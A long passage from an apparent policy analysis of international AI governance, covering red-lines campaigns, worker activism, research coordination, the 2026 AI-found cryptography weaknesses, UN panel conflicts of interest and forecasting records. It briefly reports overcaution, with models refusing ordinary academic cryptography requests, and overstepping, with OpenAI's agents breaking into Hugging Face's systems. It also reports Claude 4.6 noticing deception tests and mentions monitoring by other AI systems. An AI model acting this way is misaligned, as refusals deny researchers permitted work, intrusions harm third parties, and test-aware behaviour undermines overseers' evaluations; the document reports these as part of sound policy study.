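Charbel-Raphael was also a lead organiser of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign asking governments to agree on international red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 people and 50 organisations had signed when it began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, and those totals have since passed 300 and 90. The signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour), 11 former heads of state and ministers, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Chinese AI company Z.ai, and Wiener.

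The call doesn't endorse any particular red line, which probably made it easier to sign. Its examples include letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons and building one that can copy itself without permission. Scientists from China and the West had asked for some of the same limits in their joint statements.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains how to turn such an example into a rule. Experts first describe one clearly acceptable behaviour and one clearly unacceptable one, then use specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. A developer must then prove before release that its system will stay on the right side of the line. The article acknowledges that developers probably can't prove this for many current language models, and says they should then have to redesign the system. A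 government that applied this literally would be close to banning today's leading models. Some of the signatories may want that, but the call's 2026 deadline makes the problem harder for those who don't.

The campaign proposed steps toward its deadline. Governments could endorse the first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and the UN dialogue in Geneva could define a fuller list in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or willing countries would issue a joint statement to start them. As of early December, governments had announced no agreement of the kind the campaign called for. The US-China understanding covers only military decisions, applies only to those two countries, and has no enforcement.

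The organisers' account of their progress to mid-2026 describes preparation. They met diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries, and UNESCO set up the working group that CeSIA advised. The organisers say the same six dangers came up independently at every workshop, including loss of control, cyberattacks and harm to children. This agreement is only mildly encouraging, because one campaign organised all the workshops and people who attend an event about red lines have probably read the same lists.

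A narrower campaign can show results sooner. ControlAI has briefed more than 140 British lawmakers one by one. In Canada, one employer-funded campaigner, Samuel Buteau, used the same method to form a cross-party group of MPs, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed, according to Charbel-Raphael. Most open letters achieve less than that, though hearings are still far from legislation.

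### Pressure from AI workers

Researchers at AI companies can campaign in a way that professors can't, because their employers need them. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) examined several cases from the previous six years. The best known began in March 2018, when Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, became public. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. That spring, 50 researchers also announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a joint centre with an arms company. The university soon promised not to work on autonomous weapons.

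Belfield attributed these successes to bargaining power, which depends on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree and how well it can bear being hurt. AI specialists were scarce, and some with little experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year, so they could resign without much fear. Google couldn't easily replace them, and because it sold to the public, bad publicity could hurt its business. In one small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

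He also saw what could weaken them. Few had a union, and many had signed agreements not to discuss their work. Universities were training more specialists, and newcomers might not share the outlook of a small community that had met at the same conferences for years. He did not consider that AI might do more of the work, which would make a threat to resign less effective. Google promised not to build AI for weapons in response to the Maven protest, but removed that promise from its principles in February 2025.

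Workers have kept organising. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits, as the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* notes. In the letter of July 2026, over 1,200 workers instead asked Washington to support tools for checking international agreements. Google's employees had bargaining power over Maven because the company could cancel it by itself. Workers have no such power over a government, which would suffer little from losing their goodwill, so the July signatories had to persuade Washington through their knowledge, much as other expert advisers do.

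### More research or more advocacy?

People who want governments to act on AI risks disagree about how to divide their effort between advising officials and campaigning. Charbel-Raphael argues that political will is now the main constraint. Developers don't apply even the precautions they know about. SaferAI, a French organisation that rates their risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic, but a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 59%. He thinks officials don't make developers do more because most officials have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. At least a third of those he has met in international forums didn't know that serious people were worried. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

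Charbel-Raphael runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, as he points out, and some of his evidence is rough. He searched 1,534 submissions to the UN dialogue and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then had an AI model check the submissions for meaning, and it found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Charbel-Raphael accepted the correction but maintains that fewer than 1% discuss extinction or permanent loss of human power.

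The field's staffing leans heavily towards research. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He worked from job titles on public websites and left out government staff and most professors. Many researchers also brief officials occasionally, but the ratio is still nearly three to one after allowing for that.

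An invented example shows why he considers this a mistake. Suppose research matters only because it makes advocates more persuasive, and each researcher makes every advocate 1% more effective. Then 56 advocates and 202 researchers have the same effect as about 169 advocates working without research. If the same 258 people split evenly between the two roles, they have the effect of about 295, or 75% more. The even split does better because extra researchers add little when there are so few advocates to help.

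But research also determines whether advocates ask for the right thing. If 60 of every 100 recommendations that governments adopted did good, and the other 40 each did as much harm, the net gain would equal 20 good recommendations. If better research raised the number of good ones to 80, the net gain would be 60, three times as much with no extra advocates. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worries that early rules could lock in the wrong approach and thinks a light touch is safer. Charbel-Raphael replies that this view depends on catastrophe being unlikely, though he would still fund research that might prove him wrong.

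Whether more research would help probably depends on the measure. In California, experts recommended outside assessment of AI risks and Wiener drafted a clause on audits, but legislators took it out. Another paper on audits would not have saved the clause. A government that wanted to make developers prove they won't cross certain red lines would still need research, because by the campaign's own reasoning nobody yet knows how to produce that proof for many current models.

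Campaigning may also erode the trust that research depends on. In an online debate in 2022, many AI safety researchers concluded that people would do outreach badly and that this would cause damage. Charbel-Raphael thought this reasonable at the time, and he still faces the problem. International bodies invite CeSIA partly because it looks like a serious technical organisation, and he says a pure advocacy group can have only limited influence on them. He proposes that some organisations advise quietly while others speak bluntly. He also thinks speaking frankly is less risky now that so many prominent people have publicly warned about AI.

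Scientists who worry about superintelligence and human extinction also take a risk if they omit these subjects to stay credible, because officials may reasonably assume that the worry has passed. When the first update to the *International AI Safety Report* came out in October 2025, Connor Leahy, an AI researcher and campaigner, complained that it left out both subjects. Bengio, who chairs that report, had signed the call for red lines a few weeks earlier, as had Maria Ressa. The UN still appointed them to a panel whose reports may not recommend policy. Bengio's Turing Award and Ressa's Nobel Prize presumably helped, and officials might be less forgiving of a junior analyst who signed the same letter.

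## Coordination problems among research groups

Research groups that make their decisions separately can undermine each other without intending to, just as quiet advisers and outspoken campaigners can. It may be sensible for one group to study whatever brings it the most recognition, or to publish a result once it seems safe. But if dozens of groups do the same, a government can get ten answers to one question and none to another, or a dangerous method can be published because a single group misjudged it.

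### Choosing what to study

Suppose ten equally good groups can each work on one of two questions, and a government needs both answers equally. One question is exciting, such as whether a new model can discover drugs. The other is dull, such as whether AI companies' procedures for handling an alarming test result work. Each group has an independent 50% chance of answering the question it picks. Journals, employers and newspapers give 100 points of credit for work on the exciting question, split equally among the groups working on it, and only 8 points for work on the dull one.

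If all ten groups pick the exciting question, each gets 10 points. A group that switched would get 8, so nobody switches. The government then has a 99.9% chance of getting an answer to that question but no chance of getting one to the other. With five groups on each question, it would have about a 97% chance of each answer. The last five groups to join the exciting question raise the chance of answering it by only three percentage points.

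*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* broadly describes a field in which developers and researchers test models' capabilities almost everywhere, though with varying rigour, but few audit how companies manage risk. It calls research on forecasting AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized". Some of this research needs little more than patience. Dai and colleagues, whose work the Consensus cites, found that posts on a ChatGPT forum about emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem.

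One remedy is to agree on a list of priorities. Singapore has hosted two meetings for this purpose, in April 2025 and May 2026. The first aimed to identify safety research that people broadly agree is valuable, according to SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a page from the conference organisers. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that over 100 experts from 11 countries contributed.

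For the 2026 edition, the writers began with the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent attempts to set research priorities. They sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and everyone attending the May meeting, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

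The 2025 edition had sorted the research into three areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems after release. The new one adds a fourth, societal resilience, because incidents of misuse kept growing despite efforts to prevent them. It includes fixing software flaws faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and sharing reports of serious incidents. The 2026 edition also gives more urgency to three technical problems:

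- making open-weight models safer, since anyone can download and alter them, and they are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models
- designing tests that still work when a model recognises them as tests
- checking the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, and a note for policymakers sorts the priorities into seven areas, from cyberattacks to mental health. The list is so broad that most safety researchers will find their current project on it. It will change what researchers work on only if some of them drop their current projects, and it would be hard for 100 contributors to agree on who should.

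The Consensus is more direct about problems that research alone won't solve. It reports that the science of preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images is comparatively mature, and that developers mainly need to adopt common standards. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

The contributors hope that their list will inform research funding, but there is little evidence that funders follow it. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* (2025) announced Singapore's own grants for AI governance research on 15 April 2025, eleven days before participants gathered for that year's conference, so the grants can't have followed even the first edition. They do address one kind of neglect, since a joint project can get up to S$900,000 for technical experts and a further S$300,000 for experts in the social sciences and humanities.

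In 2026, five organisations, including Google DeepMind and the British government's research agency ARIA, put out a joint call that matched the Consensus more closely. It sought research on groups of AI agents with different owners. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* argues that making each model safe individually isn't enough, and the Consensus likewise recommends testing agents together. But the funders had very probably chosen the subject before the Consensus appeared in July. Applications closed only weeks later, on 8 August, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. The call builds on work going back to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 1986.

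A joint call can still change what a group gains by switching questions, which a list can't. In the example, a funder who added 92 points of credit to the dull question would make it worth as much as the exciting one, and the groups would spread out evenly. The $10 million would pay for only ten projects at the largest grant size, so it can fill a few gaps but would leave most of the field unchanged.

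### Deciding what to publish

Some useful research results are dangerous to share. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as a recipe for a more contagious virus. Sometimes revealing only that something is possible creates this risk, because other people then know that a search for the method can succeed.

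A group with such a result usually wants credit for it, and may also want to warn whoever is at risk. Suppose ten groups have the same result, which is in fact too dangerous to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore about 40%. For *n* groups that each make the mistake with probability *p*, the formula is

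1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With twenty groups, the chance is 64%. Bostrom and two colleagues called this tendency the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic group in the example decides for everybody, even though none of the groups is reckless.

In practice, research groups seldom make mistakes independently, because researchers read the same papers and may rely on the same safety test. Suppose that all ten groups share one judgement half the time and judge separately the other half, and that the shared judgement is wrong 5% of the time. The chance of a release then falls to about 23%. If the groups always share one judgement, it falls to 5%, the same as for a single group.

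The groups could also agree to release a result only if most of them think it is safe. This works extremely well if they judge independently, but it doesn't help if they always agree.

| How the groups make mistakes | Chance of a dangerous release if any one group can release | Chance if at least six of the ten must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40% | About 3 in a million |
| With one shared judgement half the time | 23% | 2.5% |
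| Always with one shared judgement | 5% | 5% |

Voting also increases the risk of leaks. Ten groups can't vote on a secret result until all of them know it, and any of them could then leak it.

Giving every group a veto would prevent many dangerous releases, but it could also block useful work. Suppose a result is harmless and valuable, and each of ten groups has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If any one of them can block it, the chance that it is withheld is about 40%. The case for a rule that favours caution therefore depends on whether most disputed results really are dangerous.

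### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography protects bank transfers and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Quantum computers may eventually solve some of them, so governments and companies have begun moving to post-quantum methods, which rely on different problems. In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography that human specialists had missed.

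The first results were fairly easy to publish. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and one on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected a system in use. The next day, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at finding such weaknesses, because experts were still deciding which new methods to trust.

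Later findings did affect systems in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than intended.

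Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The finder first tells whoever can fix the problem, then warns the public without giving the method, and publishes the details once most people have protected themselves. The public warning came on 2 December from three government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping and code-breaking agency. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

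Even a vague warning reveals useful information. Grubbs (2026) notes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that within five days the New York Times had named elliptic-curve cryptography, a very common family of methods, as an area of concern. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. A foreign laboratory that read both reports would know roughly where to look and that the effort might succeed.

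The NSA reportedly went beyond managing the disclosure by asking Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI-powered cryptography research. All three had done so, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The agency was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work of this kind and a right to see important findings first.

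Other accounts are less definite. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied with the request, and the joint statement announced restrictions but no pause. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, saying it worked with the companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies. This doesn't quite rule out a request to pause, since an agency worried about spies might want less of the research done.

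Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. A method earns trust by surviving attempts to break it, so fewer attempts leave less reason to trust it. Goldwasser also doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a handful of companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

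Her second argument is strong in this case because two companies found such weaknesses independently. If either had stayed silent, the other could still have published, and a third group may already be close. Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause has used up more than half of the lead.

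But VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the American work. Goldwasser's argument is weaker against theft than against independent discovery, because spies can't steal an attack that nobody has developed. A short pause could therefore make sense if theft is the more likely route, at least until the companies have better security. It makes much less sense if Chinese researchers will soon find the same weaknesses themselves, since a pause would then mostly delay the people designing replacements.

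Safeguards against misuse may also hinder legitimate research. On 8 December Anthropic tightened its rules on using its models to look for new ways to break common cryptography. The rules cover all customers, including those it had already vetted for security work. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards might block harmless research, such as the design of new cryptography and some number theory, but expected them to affect fewer than 0.006% of Opus sessions. Those could still be a large share of cryptographers' sessions.

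Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate. But he reports that models are already refusing colleagues' ordinary academic requests, including some for work the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers go without. Castro (2026) similarly argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that consumers and the government itself will be more exposed to attack if researchers can't look for flaws.

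A single referee who saw every finding would end the unilateralist's curse, because one body would make each decision once. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government should decide "who sees what when" in research on breaking encryption. The NSA has the expertise, but its job includes breaking other countries' codes, so it would sometimes have a reason to exploit a flaw before anyone fixed it. Researchers would find it easier to trust a referee that only protected systems, though it would have to hire many of the same specialists.

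### Speaking with one voice

Officials who hear contradictory advice can choose whichever version suits them, as governments did with ozone forecasts before the modellers compared their results. AI researchers give officials a lot of contradictory advice. One camp, often called AI ethics, concentrates on harms already documented, such as biased decisions and fake sexual images. The other, usually called AI safety, pays more attention to catastrophes that haven't happened, including humans losing control of AI.

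Researchers focused on AI ethics and those focused on extinction risk both want a share of the few hours a minister can give to AI. Ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming, and makes AI companies' products sound more powerful than they are. Extinction-risk researchers reply that by the time anyone could document an irreversible catastrophe, it would be too late to prevent it.

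AI researchers as a whole don't meet Haas's definition of an epistemic community, whose members share values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim. They disagree about causes even when an event is well documented. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the UN panel stressed how developers train such agents, while Tucker, Dignum and Ericson blamed the company's choices.

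Research groups also have different standards of evidence. Some want measured harm to real people, while others will accept a forecast or a laboratory test in which a model deceives its makers. These tests have become harder to interpret. The Consensus reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated Claude 4.6 and concluded that the results weren't reliable evidence of how well the model's goals matched its makers' intentions, because the model too often remarked that it was being tested. AI researchers also disagree about policy, with aims ranging from a worldwide halt to very light rules.

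The safety camp comes closer to meeting the test. Scholars who studied its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions concluded that it forms a single epistemic community. They traced its shared ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. But they defined an epistemic community by shared values and methods of producing knowledge, which are only two of Haas's four features. Of the other two, most people in the camp seem to share a causal belief, that more capable AI could escape human control, but they don't share a policy aim, since some work for the companies building advanced AI and others want those companies to stop.

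Adler found that the arms controllers had rival factions and still saw their idea become a treaty, so the safety camp may not need complete agreement to have influence. The study of the camp's culture raises the worry that the agreement it does have may not be independent. Students might join the same reading groups, learn the arguments on the same few forums, and then take jobs at companies, universities and think tanks. A minister who hears the same warning from all three kinds of institution could be hearing a single opinion repeated. As with the ten groups that always share a judgement, the three warnings would then protect against error no better than one.

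Researchers who warn of AI catastrophe could be right even if they learned from the same sources. Most cancer doctors learned from the same textbooks, and patients are right to listen when those doctors agree. But doctors can compare their beliefs with what happens to patients, and nobody has such data on AI catastrophes. The ethics camp has better data on the harms it studies, although its members could also pick up shared assumptions about which harms matter most.

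Research groups can agree on a joint message more easily if it recommends measures without saying which danger is worst. The Consensus covers AI-generated abuse images, chatbots' involvement in suicides, and loss of control. Its contributors included Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about catastrophic risk. Some of its proposals would help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. For example, developers can use much the same filtering to keep abuse images and weapons instructions out of training data, and incident reports are useful for both kinds of problem. The camps also don't need to agree on a forecast, since advisers with very different estimates can still recommend the same policy, as in the minister's choice between a race and a slowdown.

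The risk is a false consensus, in which people who disagree keep quiet or aren't invited. The Singapore Consensus left AI policy research out of its scope, so it avoided many of the sharpest disagreements. Its contributors took part as individuals, so their employers may not share their views. People who think AI safety research is misguided also had little reason to attend a meeting about its priorities.

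The Consensus also does not add independent support to the *International AI Safety Report* or the UN panel's report, since it draws on the first and Bengio sat on its steering committee too. If all three documents made the same mistake, officials would have trouble finding the people who had spotted it. A joint statement would be safer if it included a short account of who disagreed and why, even if that gave reluctant officials something to quote.

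### Working across borders

American and Chinese researchers can agree on priorities at a meeting in Singapore and still be unable to share the work once they get home. Scientists usually want to work with the best colleagues and data, wherever they are, but security officials want to avoid helping a rival. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could also make it more useful to a rival's army.

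Suppose that by sharing a safety method, a country would lose 2 points of its lead over a rival but prevent accidents in the rival's laboratories that would have done the country 5 points of harm. The country should share the method even if it gets nothing back. If the method would also improve the rival's weapons, doing 8 points of harm, the country should keep it secret. Nobody can measure these harms well, and officials who will be blamed for a leak have good reason to assume that the method would help the rival's weapons. If both governments withhold their methods for this reason, each loses protection from the other's mistakes.

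The Consensus calls the first kind of work, including some verification tools, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, an area of mutual interest, and compares it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The comparison is encouraging but a little generous, because aircraft makers compete only for customers, while rival countries may also have to consider war with each other. The cryptography findings also show why it is hard to sort evaluations into safe and unsafe kinds, since testing whether a model can break a code may produce a way to break it. Two countries could probably exchange thresholds and summaries of results more easily than the tests themselves.

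Security rules can also divide researchers within a single company. American AI companies employ many foreign experts. Reuters reported that if the NSA required clearances, companies would have to seek exemptions for these people or keep important work for American staff. One source said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and no longer be able to read it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expected foreign companies to do the research that Americans couldn't, because there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". In the 1990s the US government tried and failed to control the use and export of advanced encryption software.

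Visas are another barrier. In 2020 the United States barred graduate students and researchers it linked to Chinese institutions supporting the military. As Xiao Qian noted, some researchers already worry about attending joint meetings. Grubbs predicts that the new limits on cryptography will lead some of the best foreign students to choose other countries and some American cryptographers to move to Europe, though the limits are only days old and he has no figures yet. Researchers who leave would take their knowledge with them, which a security agency would want to avoid.

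Meetings in third countries avoid some of these obstacles, though they can't replace years of work in the same laboratory. The two-day Singapore exchange brought people from Chinese companies, universities and a state-backed institute together with Americans from rival companies, and the published agenda gives them a harmless reason to stay in touch.

Engineers may also be able to reduce how much the two sides have to reveal. The Consensus describes secure facilities for testing models, where ideally the outside testers couldn't copy the model's parameters and the developer couldn't see exactly which tests they ran, so it couldn't train the model to pass them. Experts already know that such facilities are possible, but they still have to decide how much access each kind of test needs. Somebody also has to pay for the engineering, which would benefit every developer but bring little recognition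 to whoever builds it.

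## Funding, company ties and forecasting record

AI companies pay for much of the research on AI, and fortunes made from those companies may soon pay for much of the work that checks on them. An official could reasonably wonder whether experts with such ties give honest advice, and why anyone should listen to experts whose forecasts have been wrong.

### How companies and donors influence advice

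Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society to learn how industry influences policy and when this becomes regulatory capture. They define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes good policies that industry influenced and bad policies that it didn't.

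Fifteen of the 17 interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten influence over academics, and nine said that companies control what information officials get. The number of American lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, and industry organisations hired 85% of them. The interviews record the worries of people outside the companies and can't establish how often the influence changed a law.

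Funders can influence research by choosing which questions get studied, without changing anyone's conclusions. Oweke writes that industry funding skews AI research heavily towards commercial uses, at the expense of work on AI's effects on society. Even if each study is honest, an official who wants to know how chatbots affect lonely teenagers will find less to read than an engineer who wants to make chatbots faster.

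Companies also decide who can examine their models and data. Suppose outside researchers ask to test ten features of a model, and the company refuses access to the two it expects to perform badly. The researchers publish eight accurate, reassuring studies, and an official who reads them all will think the model is safer than it is.

Career plans can also influence researchers and officials, who may hesitate to embarrass a company they hope to work for. This probably affects junior people most, since well-known specialists can easily find another job.

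A shared outlook is the hardest influence to detect, because it can occur without any payment. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they know socially, admire or see as part of their own group. A former company researcher may sincerely believe that nobody can slow AI down because their colleagues there all believed it. Wei and colleagues propose remedies for most kinds of influence, but for this one they only call for more research.

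Accusations of capture can be a lobbying tactic. A company that dislikes a licensing rule can say its bigger rivals want the rule to keep newcomers out. This is sometimes true, but companies also gain from weak rules, so an official can't tell from a rule's strictness whether industry got what it wanted.

Charities are an alternative to company funding, but the two are getting harder to separate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit funded by a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He assumed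 that Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares, which Anthropic did in November.

Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. This gives a single investigator only a small incentive to go easy on them. If a critical report took 1% off the value of AI companies and Redwood's grant shrank in proportion, Redwood would lose $360,000, but it could lose far more by getting a reputation for leniency. A bigger problem is that funding would rise and fall for the whole field at once. In a slump, the people checking on AI companies would run short of money just when the companies had the most reason to cut corners.

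### The UN panel and its donors

The UN's scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence for governments but may not recommend policy, has faced the most public questions about its independence. Four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at US technology companies. The UN's *Panel Members* page shows that Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral works at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel works at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Oweke notes that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their own staff's unfavourable research.

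The panel's business ties extend beyond American companies. Its 40 members also include a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and at least three academics who helped found AI firms. None of the members lists a job at OpenAI or Anthropic.

The panel has named its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that originated in technology wealth. In July, Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had given no amounts, conditions or declarations of individual members' interests. They added that this was "not evidence of capture".

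On 25 September, four days after the panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident, the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). According to the newspaper, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation.

The members' jobs and the panel's funders are documented. The claim of ties to OpenAI's and Anthropic's backers comes from the newspaper's reporting, and the UN's reported response makes it more credible. Any claim that these jobs, funders or ties changed what the panel wrote is an inference.

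People who draw that inference usually point to the panel's choice of subject. In July, Tucker and colleagues observed that the panel's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophe matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity. In October, they asked why the panel had begun with an incident involving AI agents, and why it had treated a familiar failure of security and oversight as a new kind of risk. But the incident was also an obvious choice, since it had just happened and detailed accounts of it were available.

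The brief seems unlikely to have been meant to help OpenAI, because it blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity. Critics can answer that stories about uncontrollable AI make a company's products sound powerful, which might please its investors. If both a harsh brief and a gentle one would count as signs of donor influence, the text can't show whether donors influenced it. Records of how the panel chose its subject would be better evidence, and Tucker and colleagues have asked the panel to publish its methods and summaries of its meetings.

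### Can governments do without company experts?

Much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside companies. Hardly anyone else has trained one of the largest models, and the panel couldn't have written its brief without disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Wei and colleagues worry about regulatory capture but still call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators expertise and shows them what companies are doing.

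This is a strong argument for getting information from companies, but a weaker one for giving their employees seats on a panel. A Google DeepMind researcher can explain how developers usually train a model and spot a naive mistake in a draft, but probably couldn't reveal an unpublished test result without breaking a confidentiality agreement. A government that wants such results must either require companies by law to report them or have its own staff run the tests.

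Removing the four company employees wouldn't make the panel's evidence independent either. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warned in its July report about developers assessing their own systems, but relied heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and people close to them.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: experts declare their interests | Hidden ties | Readers don't know how much to discount the advice |
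| Recusal: experts withdraw from work that affects their interests | A stake in one company or subject | Hard to apply to a report that covers the whole industry |
| Public funding: governments pay for the work | Donors who choose the questions | Gives no access to companies' models, and governments have interests too |
| Mixed membership: people with and without industry ties work together | Company staff controlling the conclusions | Members without financial ties may still share the industry's outlook |

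Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and the UN has already strengthened its rule for its scientific panel on AI. A June 2025 draft (UN, 2025) only encouraged candidates to declare conflicts of interest. The resolution adopted in August (UN General Assembly, 2025) requires candidates to declare them when nominated and, if appointed, to keep their declarations up to date.

Disclosing interests to the UN does not make them public, however. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to follow the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' individual disclosure forms in a searchable database. They compare this with the World Health Organization, which discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC, which keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Publishing the forms could also protect the panel's members, since the InterAcademy Partnership's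 *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a network of science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent.

Tucker and colleagues disclosed their ties at the end of the July article. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article had received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can therefore judge whether these ties matter, but they can't do the same for the ties of the panel's members.

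Disclosure alone lets an expert with a conflict of interest keep taking part, so Tucker and colleagues also want a committee that can make members withdraw. This would work well for a brief on a single company but badly for the annual report, because a Microsoft employee would have to withdraw from most of it.

They recommend pooled funding, so that nobody can trace one government's money to one report. Wei and colleagues would add public computing facilities, since independent researchers who can't afford to run experiments still depend on companies. Public money also has risks, because a government with a national AI champion may not want to pay for research that makes that company look dangerous.

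The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have kept people with direct ties to industry or government off the central committee but allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The EU (2025) set a stricter rule for the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act, whose experts should be independent of every company that provides AI systems or models. The stricter rule makes sense there because the panel's advice could lead to a fine. The UN panel has no such power, so the Oxford design probably suits it better. It keeps company knowledge available while leaving the conclusions to people without direct industry ties.

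### What the forecasting record shows

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI had mostly advanced faster than predicted.

| Group | Overall record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events | Much too slow, like the general public | They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026; the companies reached $100 billion by July |
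| AI researchers | Better, but still too slow | In late 2024 their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054; it seems to have solved one in September 2026 |
| AI company leaders | Slightly too fast | What they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 |

Todd was one of the forecasters he scored. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the one in the table by the end of 2027.

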